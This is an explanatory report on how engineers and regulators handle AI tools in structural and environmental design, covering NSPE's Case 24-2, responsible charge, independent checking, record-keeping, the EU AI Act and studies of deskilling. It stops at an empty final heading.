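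The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional society, has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, concerns an environmental engineer called Engineer A. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was a less confident writer and had relied on a supervisor to review drafts. The supervisor had recently retired, so Engineer A used AI software to draft both the report and the plans.

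Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client was satisfied with the report, apart from small edits, but thought it read as if two people had written it. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations require.

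The board reached three conclusions:

1. **The report** was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly, but had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. **The plans** were unethical because Engineer A sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. Using AI to draft them was not unethical in itself.
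3. **Disclosure** was not an obligation, unless the contract required it. The board still encourages engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

Engineer A put more effort into the document that was less likely to hurt anyone, perhaps because writing was Engineer A's weaker skill. The fault in the plans was also an omission, which is the kind a quick review is worst at finding. A reviewer can see a misaligned dimension on the page but has to remember that a missing safety feature should be there. Listing the features the regulations require before opening the plans would have made the omission much easier to spot.

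The board's third conclusion doesn't fit well with its own discussion, where it argues that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, is stricter. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders whenever AI materially influences a deliverable.

The board also treats uploading data to an "open-source interface" as making it public. That is too simple, because a firm can run open-source software on its own computers. Confidentiality depends on where the data goes and who can read it there.

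### Responsible charge and whole-design tools

Responsible charge is the US professional requirement that a licensed engineer direct the engineering work throughout. The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement requires the engineer to be active "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in developing them doesn't meet the requirement.

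If a tool turns one prompt into a complete design and then offers an "Approve" button, an engineer could check every line of that design and still not have been in responsible charge, because the tool chose the layout, materials and supports before the engineer saw anything. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the result and understand it before accepting it.

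A tool could support this by stopping at the main decisions:

1. The engineer sets the brief, including the site, the loads and any constraints.
2. The tool suggests several layouts, and the engineer chooses one or sketches another.
3. The tool lists its modelling assumptions, and the engineer confirms or changes them before the solver runs.
4. The engineer reviews the results and changes the design where necessary.
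5. The engineer compares the finished drawings with the brief.

For the slab in CROSS's Report 886, someone would have had to confirm at the third step that a blockwork wall could act as continuous concrete. The stops need to involve real choices, because an engineer can click "Next" at all five with no more engagement than approving the whole design in one click.

This definition leaves unclear how much an engineer can delegate to AI. NSPE allows decisions by "others" under the engineer's control, and presumably had people in mind. The comparison with an intern suggests that a tool could propose routine details, such as bolt sizes, within rules the engineer has set.

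State boards, not NSPE, license engineers, and their guidance varies. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors takes a position close to NSPE's in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The engineer must be directly involved while the work is in progress and must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Reproducing the output is easy for the 6 m beam. If an AI picks one frame out of 10,000 candidates, an engineer could reproduce the check on the chosen frame but probably not the search. The board doesn't say whether reproducing the check would be enough.

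The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a software tool that licensees may use if they oversee and review it. Read on its own, that guidance might allow an engineer to seal a finished AI design after reviewing it. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings the US licensing boards together, adopted a common position in 2025 calling for independent checks and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that the statement was not part of Idaho law.

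NCEES also forbids engineers to use AI to practise outside their competence. In Case 98-3, NSPE's board considered an engineer who bought a CD-ROM whose sellers promised that anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board found it unethical to offer design services on the basis of the CD-ROM. LLMs make it more tempting to work outside one's competence, because they can produce a plausible draft in almost any field, including those where the engineer is least able to find the errors.

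### The junior-engineer rule and the 2025 advice on calculation

The companion document on LLMs to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat an LLM as an inexperienced junior. They should expect mistakes, but shouldn't expect it to ask for help as a good junior would. The document recommends that engineers request one step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's moment resistance with its clause number, and check the formula against the standard. It also advises them to tell the LLM not to calculate, because a human should work through the numbers.

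Checking an LLM's work as closely as a junior engineer's is a useful minimum, but an LLM's mistakes are less predictable. A reviewer can usually trust a graduate who solves hard beam problems to notice when a load exceeds a beam's strength. In Yang and Wang's tests, Opus 4.8 solved most of the hard problems but also accepted most of the impossible ones. A graduate who is asked why they chose a support condition will also probably give the real reason. An LLM can also produce 200 calculations at once, which few graduates do.

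The advice on calculation rests on weak evidence, a model's description of its own abilities rather than a test of them. The institution asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, how reliable LLMs are at calculations, then checked the answer and published it in June 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 solved all of Yang and Wang's standard mechanics problems, so arithmetic is no longer a good reason not to use them for textbook calculations. But some weaker models failed most of the same problems, so the advice still suits a firm that doesn't know which model its assistant uses.

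A better rule for 2026 would be to let a solver do the arithmetic while the engineer decides what it should calculate. ChatGPT's answer was already consistent with this, since it listed writing code for calculations among the things LLMs do well. The institution's advice to check every equation and reference against the standard has held up much better. Engineers may also want to do some calculations by hand to keep the skill.

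### Why an LLM should not be the checker

The institution strongly discourages firms from using LLMs to approve structural designs without human review. Designers may use an LLM to look for omissions or inconsistencies in their own reasoning, but a competent, professionally licensed person must then check the work and accept responsibility for it.

Yang and Wang's results support both parts of this advice. Opus 4.8 was good at finding wrong steps in worked solutions, so it could be a useful extra reader. However, a firm that used it as its only checker would miss many problems that contain a defective premise.

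For more demanding checks, the institution refers to the UK's *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges*, which sorts checks into categories from 0 to 3. Higher categories apply to more complex or risky structures and require more independence. For Categories 2 and 3, the institution requires separate people, processes and tools. In the documents they hand to the checker, the designer must record which LLM they used. The checker must not use the same LLM or any tool built on the same underlying model.

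This is harder than it looks, because many company tools are "wrappers", which add an interface and some instructions to a commercial model. Two tools with different names may send the same drawing to the same model. A firm therefore has to ask its supplier which model each tool uses, and ask again after updates.

A second check can lose most of its benefit if the checker is prone to the same errors as the model being checked. Suppose a model makes errors in 50 of 1,000 calculations, and a separate checker finds 80% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, 10 errors remain. Now suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from misreading a drawing symbol, and the checker uses the same model and misreads it too. The checker finds none of those 30 and 16 of the other 20, so 34 errors remain, although its report would look just as thorough as in the first case.

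These numbers are invented, and the institution gives no measurements of how often two models share an error. In Yang and Wang's results, most of the misses by three recent Anthropic models concerned the beam that lifts off its bed. This may be because related models have similar weaknesses, or only because those problems were the hardest. Until someone measures how often models share errors, a checker who uses an LLM should choose one from a different company rather than just a different version.

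An independent check should start from the drawings and the brief. If it starts from the designer's file, it inherits assumptions such as the concrete wall in Report 886, even if it uses a different model.

### Advice from Europe and New Zealand

In July 2026, Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* sorted AI uses by risk:

| Risk | Examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|
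| Low | Formatting, summaries of non-critical information | Basic review |
| Medium | Technical summaries, preliminary analysis | Review by a competent engineer and comparison with known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Design decisions, safety-critical elements, compliance, formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceability to sources and assumptions, independent review |

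In a guide current to July 2025, Engineering New Zealand lists what AI can and can't do. It allows engineers to use AI to look for overlooked load combinations and to do repetitive calculations "like factored loads". Its British counterpart had published the opposite advice on such calculations a month earlier. Engineers must still verify all key outputs, and they remain liable for their decisions.

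Risk tiers are the better basis for a tool's rules, because the same task can be harmless or dangerous. Leaving out the load factors hardly matters in a rough cost estimate, but in the final check of the 6 m beam it makes a failing beam appear to pass. Engineers Europe would put that check in the high tier, since it decides whether the design is acceptable. The weakness of the tiers is that someone has to assign them, and a "preliminary analysis" can become the final design if nobody returns to it.

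The New Zealand guide covers restrictions on uploading standards to AI tools, which the European note does not. Engineers need written permission to upload New Zealand standards, even if they have bought a copy. They can instead give the tool their own summary of the relevant provisions. But if the summary omits a load combination, an LLM relying on it can't identify that combination as missing. Engineering New Zealand therefore tells engineers to check the output against the official text and to record which edition they used, how they gave its content to the tool and any permission they received.

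### What a tool must record

Most of these bodies want records, for slightly different reasons. PEGNL requires the tool's name, version and source, the role AI played, the validation steps and traceable references, in enough detail for an internal review or a disciplinary hearing. North Carolina wants records of inputs and outputs that demonstrate responsible charge. The Institution of Structural Engineers wants the model named so that a checker can avoid using it. A tool can meet all these needs with one record that it fills in as the engineer works.

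| Record | What it makes possible | Example for the 6 m beam |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version, including the solver | Finding every design that a faulty version affected, and choosing a different model for the check | The exact identifiers on the day of the calculation |
| Inputs | Repeating the work | The request and the floor drawing, with its revision number |
| Sources | Checking a value without guessing where it came from | EN 1990, with edition and clause, for the factors 1.35 and 1.5 |
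| Edits | Showing that the engineer directed the work | "Replaced the 55 kNm beam with a 75 kNm beam", with name, time and reason |
| Unresolved warnings | Preventing an open question from disappearing | "Deflection not checked" |
| Acceptance | Showing who took responsibility for what | "Ends free to rotate", accepted by a named engineer from the connection drawing |

Engineers should accept assumptions individually or in groups of similar items. One signature for a 60-page report doesn't show whether anybody considered how the beam ends are held. The record should also include the version of the drawing that the engineer saw. If an architect later moves a wall, the tool can then reopen every acceptance that depended on the old drawing.

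The tool should fill in as much of the record as it can, because engineers under pressure will skip a form or complete it from memory. But the engineer has to give the reasons for edits. If the LLM writes them, the record will contain plausible explanations for decisions that the engineer may have made for other reasons, or never made.

### A hazard analysis of the tool itself

A record can also be faulty. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a July 2026 paper from Iowa State University, describes a tool that uses LLMs to carry out STPA, a hazard analysis method. The researchers then applied STPA to this kind of tool, an approach they call "meta-STPA". They treated the LLM, the automatic checks, the comparison between models, the export function and the engineer as controllers, and asked how each could cause harm.

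They found several faults that concern records:

- The tool never logs a call to the LLM.
- The model changes between runs without anyone noticing, so two results that look comparable are not.
- The tool's standing instructions to the LLM change without a record.
- Someone emails a report while the checks still show unresolved errors.
- The comparison between models reports disagreement because they used different words for the same thing.

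The last fault was in the tool itself. An early version matched entries by their identifiers and reported 100% disagreement when two models had used synonyms. The current version compares the words in each entry, but still undercounted matches by 43 to 61 percentage points compared with a method based on meaning. An engineer who read in such a record that the models disagreed could waste hours on a difference in vocabulary.

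With each run, the tool saves the model's name, its settings and a hash of both the system description and the standing instructions, so that changes to them don't go unnoticed. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. The tool also blocks PDFs and emails until the automatic checks find no errors, to keep unfinished reports from leaving the office. The engineer can override the block by writing a justification, which the tool saves. A plain working copy is always available, so the engineer can read and repair a failing analysis.

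This design is good but has some gaps. By default, the log keeps only hashes of the prompts and replies, to protect sensitive data. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved text is the original, but can't recover a lost text from it. A firm that needs its inputs and outputs for a regulator therefore has to store the full text securely. Running the analysis again may not reproduce the original output, because suppliers can change a hosted model and the same settings don't guarantee the same answer. In three runs on the same description, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 253 unsafe control actions, with a standard deviation of about 17.

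The checks that can block an export test structure and wording, such as whether every entry has a confidence level and whether a constraint contains vague terms like "adequate". A hazard analysis could pass all of them and still omit the most important hazard. The tool also accepts any non-blank justification for an override, even "urgent".

The published list of log fields covers each LLM call in detail, including its length and delay. The biggest gap is that it has no field for an engineer's edits or for who accepted each entry, so an investigator could identify the model that proposed a hazard but not the person who deleted it.

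The researchers also tested whether LLMs could find these faults on their own. Two strong models analysed a description of the tool and raised all eight record-keeping and security principles that the researchers had derived, while a weaker pair raised three. The strong pair also raised all eight for a code-review tool whose description mentioned neither logging nor version control. But the results were scored by keyword search, and no safety engineers have reviewed them. A firm could still try this on its own assistant in an afternoon, with its engineers listing faults before they look at the LLM's list.

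### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. It probably does not cover most assistants in a design office, because they are not high-risk in the legal sense.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I of the EU AI Act, or a safety component of one. In either case, the product must need a third-party safety assessment. A safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The areas Annex III covers include critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to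 the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts beam calculations for a building | No. It is not part of a listed product, and structural design is not a listed use. | – |
| Assistant that drafts the hazard analysis of a lift | No. Engineers use it to design the lift, but it is not part of the lift. | – |
| AI in a lift that detects worn safety parts | Yes, if the lift needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
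| AI that adjusts combustion in a gas boiler | Yes, if its failure could cause carbon monoxide or fire and the boiler needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that keeps the pressure in a public water network safe | Yes, as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |

The boiler is one of the Commission's examples. Its AI is only meant to save energy, but it still counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The "no" for the lift's hazard analysis is less certain. The guidelines define a safety component as part of the product, but a bad analysis could endanger passengers as much as a bad sensor.

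Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May, before the amendment took effect. Their section on general principles states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

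### Responsibility without the means to check

Critics could object that all these rules protect everyone except the engineer. A firm buys an assistant to save time, the supplier keeps the model's workings secret, and the engineer who signs takes the blame for errors they weren't given time to find. Checking 200 beams at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours. If the manager allows four, the engineer has just over a minute per beam, and making the engineer liable doesn't make the check any better.

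Some of the rules support this objection. PEGNL does not let engineers use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. It accepts that they often can't inspect an LLM or its training data, and expects more human review to compensate. Engineers therefore have more work to do when a supplier discloses less. In Case 24-2, NSPE's board acknowledged that Engineer A was working without the usual reviewer, but its conclusions address only Engineer A's conduct, not whether anyone should have replaced that reviewer.

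Liability still has a purpose. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse to sign, and a refusal can stop a project in a way that a complaint about workload can't. Bengio and colleagues also report that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. In the earlier condition for when checking is worthwhile, *c* < *pL*, liability raises the reviewer's share of the loss, *L*, but doesn't reduce the effort of checking, *c*, which depends on the tool and the schedule. If the tool and schedule make checking impossible, a liable engineer can only refuse to sign or sign and risk the loss.

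The firm and the supplier therefore need duties of their own. PEGNL already requires firms to have internal policies on approved tools and workflows. A firm could add a minimum checking time for each type of work and a named second reviewer for serious cases, and allow for both in its schedule. A supplier could commit to announcing model changes and known faults, since the engineer has no other way to learn about them.

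A log showing that an engineer accepted 200 beams in 40 minutes is strong evidence against that engineer. The log would be fairer if it also showed that the engineer had asked for two more days and the missing connection drawings, and who had refused the request. The tool should also let the engineer sign for part of the work. If the engineer had time to check only 50 beams, the report should list the other 150 as "not reviewed" and stay unsealed until someone has checked them.

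## Keeping and building engineers' skills

More time to check only helps engineers who know what to look for. An engineer with a whole day to check 50 beams can still miss a wrong support assumption if they can't picture how the beam would bend. Deskilling can mean that an experienced engineer loses this skill or that a graduate never acquires it.

Researchers can detect skill loss by testing the same people before and after they start using AI. To find out whether AI keeps people from learning a skill in the first place, researchers have to compare learners who use AI with similar learners who don't. The remedies also differ, since an engineer who has lost a skill may need only practice, while a graduate who never learned it needs teaching.

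The same person can face both risks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats expertise as specific to a field, so a professional who takes up an unfamiliar tool is a learner again. By that reasoning, a senior steel designer working on a first timber building is also a learner.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation removes the practice people need to supervise it. She was writing mainly about operators of industrial plants:

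1. Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.
3. Automation takes away the daily work that provided both.
4. The operator has to take over when something is wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

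Bainbridge also noted that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. If the same is true of engineering, a firm that adopts an AI assistant could see good results for years because its reviewers learned the work without one, and the loss of skills would become apparent only when those reviewers retired.

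Making people keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. An operator also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the result is acceptable, which still requires knowledge of the process.

Unlike plant operators, engineers rarely have to take over within seconds, and they can look up a forgotten formula. But they have to suspect that something is wrong before they look anything up.

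### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible adenomas (precancerous growths) during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

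The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

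Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that people who use AI continuously become less motivated and less focused without it. Similarly, an engineer might still be able to estimate a bending moment but no longer bother to. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a wrong design would go unnoticed in both cases.

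A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
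| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. The lasting gain suggested by their later rate of 36.3% almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. No group trained without AI, so the trial can't show whether these doctors would have learned more without it.

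The two studies may not conflict, because a modest decline in detection would fit both results. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish doctors also had AI only on some days and may have relaxed on the others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it completely. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that the decline needs confirmation and that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

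People can also forget skills when they rely on automation that doesn't use AI. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used conventional automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on acquiring a skill. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

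According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer of AI work needs most. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

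Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors per person, compared with one in the AI group. They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
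| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The people in the last row were the slowest and learned the least. Engineers could fall into the same pattern, because repeatedly asking an assistant whether a calculation is right can feel like careful checking.

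The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. The experiment also covered only about an hour of work with a library that participants didn't need to learn for their jobs. It shows that access to AI can reduce learning, but not how much learning a graduate would lose over several years.

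Other trials summarised by Fan tested people later and got mixed results. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), which had 211 participants, access to an assistant instead raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while people who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

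Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim in either direction about whole populations. Trials measure learning in small groups, while the companies that run AI assistants can see millions of conversations but not what users can do without help.

### What programmers and students report

Two self-report studies describe how reliance develops over longer periods. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Most said they routinely used LLMs at work to save time. Some turned to an LLM before the documentation or a colleague, but said they still verified its output. The survey did not aim to estimate how common these habits are, and people who have stopped checking carefully may not realise it.

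Engineers who ask colleagues questions less often may learn less from their experience. For example, a graduate who asks a senior engineer about an assumed support condition may also hear about a building where that assumption failed.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) collected surveys and held focus groups with 43 software engineering students who used AI in a semester-long team project. Some students first let AI make design decisions and then let it write code they could not evaluate. They ended up stuck with their own program, which they did not understand, and this made them depend on AI even more. They reported feeling ashamed and disconnected from their work.

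Others kept or regained control. They worked in small steps they could test, edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the result. They said that less pressing deadlines and some teaching on using AI helped them learn what they were missing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these changes caused the recovery.

Students described the problem only in open answers and focus groups, not in the multiple-choice survey items. A firm that wants to know how its graduates are coping would therefore probably miss the problem if it relied on an annual form with a box for "I understand the AI's output".

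### Civil and mechanical engineers

None of these trials involved practising civil or mechanical engineers. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to structural design. It covers a Boston University course on the forces in trusses, frames and beams. Of the 196 students, 105 agreed to take part, and the researchers linked these students' own reports of AI use to their grades. The course banned AI in quizzes and exams, so those grades reflect what students could do alone.

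Geng and colleagues report preliminary results that show what they call complex relationships between reliance on AI and grades. These results can't establish cause and effect, because struggling students may use AI more and the researchers had no measure of earlier ability. One class also saw nine short demonstrations of how to use AI and check its work, but the study's lead researcher taught that class, so it is hard to separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the teaching.

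Geng and colleagues describe an earlier study of a chatbot in a statics course. Few students pasted whole problems into it, and those who did tended to do so late at night, outside office hours. Perhaps they wanted answers most when nobody was there to help. If so, a firm that leaves graduates alone with an AI assistant and a deadline can expect them to paste in whole problems too.

For practising engineers, Prevatt offers only an argument. He thinks judgement grows through long responsibility for a project. If a firm splits the work into tasks and shares them between people and machines, he argues, it still gets its drawings and reports, but nobody builds up that experience. The firm's results may look adequate while individual engineers' understanding declines, which becomes visible only across many projects and years.

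This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's emphasis on feedback, but it is hard to test because good results today would be possible whether or not Prevatt is right. His main example shows a different problem, a profession failing to use what it knows, which can happen even if every engineer has good judgement. Research after a 1970 tornado in Lubbock, Texas, identified ways to make houses resist wind better, but model building codes and standard practice have not systematically adopted them.

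A graduate who does every calculation by hand but never sees the building would still miss much of what he considers essential. A firm could therefore keep each graduate on at least one project from the first sketch to completion, including site visits. This would make staffing less flexible, because the firm couldn't move that person to whichever job is busiest.

### Working first and explaining the result

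A graduate can do the work before seeing the assistant's answer, as the group without AI did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. That group took only slightly longer on average, but four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Entering an estimate before the result appears takes less time, but it exercises only part of the skill, so graduates should also do some complete calculations. In a building with 200 beams, a graduate could design five different ones by hand, which would take a little over three hours at 40 minutes each.

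Retyping an AI's answer is no substitute for working it out. In the experiment, people who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. A graduate who copies an AI assistant's calculation into a spreadsheet line by line probably learns little from the typing.

A firm can also ask graduates to explain why an output is right. For the 6 m beam, a senior engineer could ask why the moment is 64.8 kNm, how it would change if the ends could not rotate, and which drawing shows whether they can. The evidence for this practice is indirect. The programmers who asked follow-up questions about AI-written code did well, but there were only two, and they received explanations instead of giving them.

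Questions alone may not be enough for beginners. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students, in which 12.1% revised their work after feedback that only prompted them to reflect. When the feedback also gave specific directions, 27.5% did. A senior engineer should correct a weak explanation, not just ask for a better one. Doing this for ten minutes a day with one graduate takes about 40 hours a year. A graduate who prepares by asking the assistant for an explanation may only be reciting it, but the senior engineer can make this harder by changing a support or a load during the conversation.

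### Hints in place of solutions

Hints have some of the best experimental support. In a trial summarised by Fan, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,000 school students who used one of two versions of a GPT-4 maths tutor or had no AI. The ordinary version improved results in practice sessions by 48% but lowered scores by 17% in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The hints seem to have avoided the harm, but there is no sign that students learned more from them than from ordinary practice.

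In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, using AI also made people worse at later work without it. The effect was mainly among those who had asked the AI for solutions rather than hints. Participants chose what to ask for, so this difference is weaker evidence than the tutor experiment.

Suppose a graduate forgets the load factors for the 6 m beam. The tool could give the solution by replacing 45 kNm with 64.8 kNm, or it could give a hint, such as "Which loads should you use for a strength check?" With the hint, the graduate has to remember or look up the difference between loads for strength and loads for deflection. If the graduate is still stuck, the next hint could name the standard. Hints take longer, and a graduate in a hurry can get the full answer from another chatbot.

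Hints suit a graduate's own work but not the review of a finished design. The experiments on partial explanations suggest that hiding steps from a reviewer can make errors harder to find. The firm should therefore set the tool for either learning or checking on each task.

The assistant can also comment on work the graduate has already finished. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), also in Fan's summary, participants practised empathic communication with AI evaluation and guidance and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Empathic communication is very different from beam design, but LLMs are good at finding wrong steps in worked solutions. They are less reliable at detecting false premises, so a senior engineer still has to look at the structural model.

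### Regular unaided practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator could be enough to teach the plant's basic behavior. Trainers could also use a simulator to present rare events that they knew about but the trainee did not.

An engineering firm could set aside two hours every fortnight for its engineers to solve problems without AI. This is 2.5% of their time if they work 40 hours a week, so a firm with 20 engineers would use the equivalent of half of one engineer's time. The problems should include choosing the structural model. For example, an engineer could take the drawings of the house in CROSS's Report 886, sketch how the slab would bend under the wall, and estimate the reinforcement before reading what happened.

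No direct evidence shows that such sessions preserve engineering skills, and the doctors in the Polish study found fewer adenomas even though they kept doing examinations without AI. They may have had too little feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out that day. Practice sessions should therefore end with the right answer and a discussion of the mistakes.

### Withholding tools from the most junior engineers

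The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that a firm may deskill its younger engineers if AI does the tasks that graduates used to do. It makes the strictest proposal, which is to keep such tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. The guidance cites no trial and doesn't specify how graduates would show this understanding.

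The results with programmers support part of the proposal, because beginners who handed the work to AI learned little. But a complete ban would remove the explanations that seem to help people learn. Bans are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite clearer instructions. Graduates have more to lose than online participants if they break a rule, but they also have more pressing deadlines.

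Withholding tools costs the firm some of the time it hoped to save, and graduates still need to learn to supervise AI. A firm could instead restrict what the assistant does, and lift the restrictions for one type of work at a time:

| Stage | Graduate's work | What the assistant may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The whole calculation | Explain concepts and help find clauses | Completes several varied examples alone and can explain them |
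| Comparing | The whole calculation | Give hints, then show its own version | Can find the cause of each difference |
| Supervising | Assumptions, estimate and review | Draft the calculation | Repeats an example without AI from time to time |

A graduate could then be supervising work on simple beams while still learning about retaining walls. The same table would apply to a senior engineer who moves into a new field, which makes the restrictions less insulting to graduates. A senior engineer would have to assess each step, and a firm short of them may be tempted to pass everyone.

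### The comparison with calculators and finite element software

Prevatt reports that senior engineers see AI as another tool, like the slide rule, the calculator or finite element software. Those tools also displaced skills, and few people would want to give them up. An engineer who can't do long division on paper can still notice that a beam is too small. Engineers can also use the time saved on arithmetic to compare more designs.

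A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so engineers who used one had to estimate the size of every result. Calculators made that estimate unnecessary, and engineers lost the habit. An AI tool that asks engineers for an estimate before showing its answer restores it.

Finite element software also has drawbacks. It allowed the designers in Report 886 to finish the design without the ability to notice a badly under-reinforced slab, whether they had lost that ability or never had it.

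A calculator or solver leaves the engineer to decide what to calculate, while an AI assistant can also choose the model, the loads and the method. Fan points out that education adapted to earlier technology by moving students on to harder work that machines could not do, and that students now hand over much of that work too. In Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations, creating something accounted for 39.8% and analysing something for 30.2%. These figures show what students asked for and don't measure what they learned, but they suggest that moving students on to harder work is no longer enough on its own.

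### Which skills to keep

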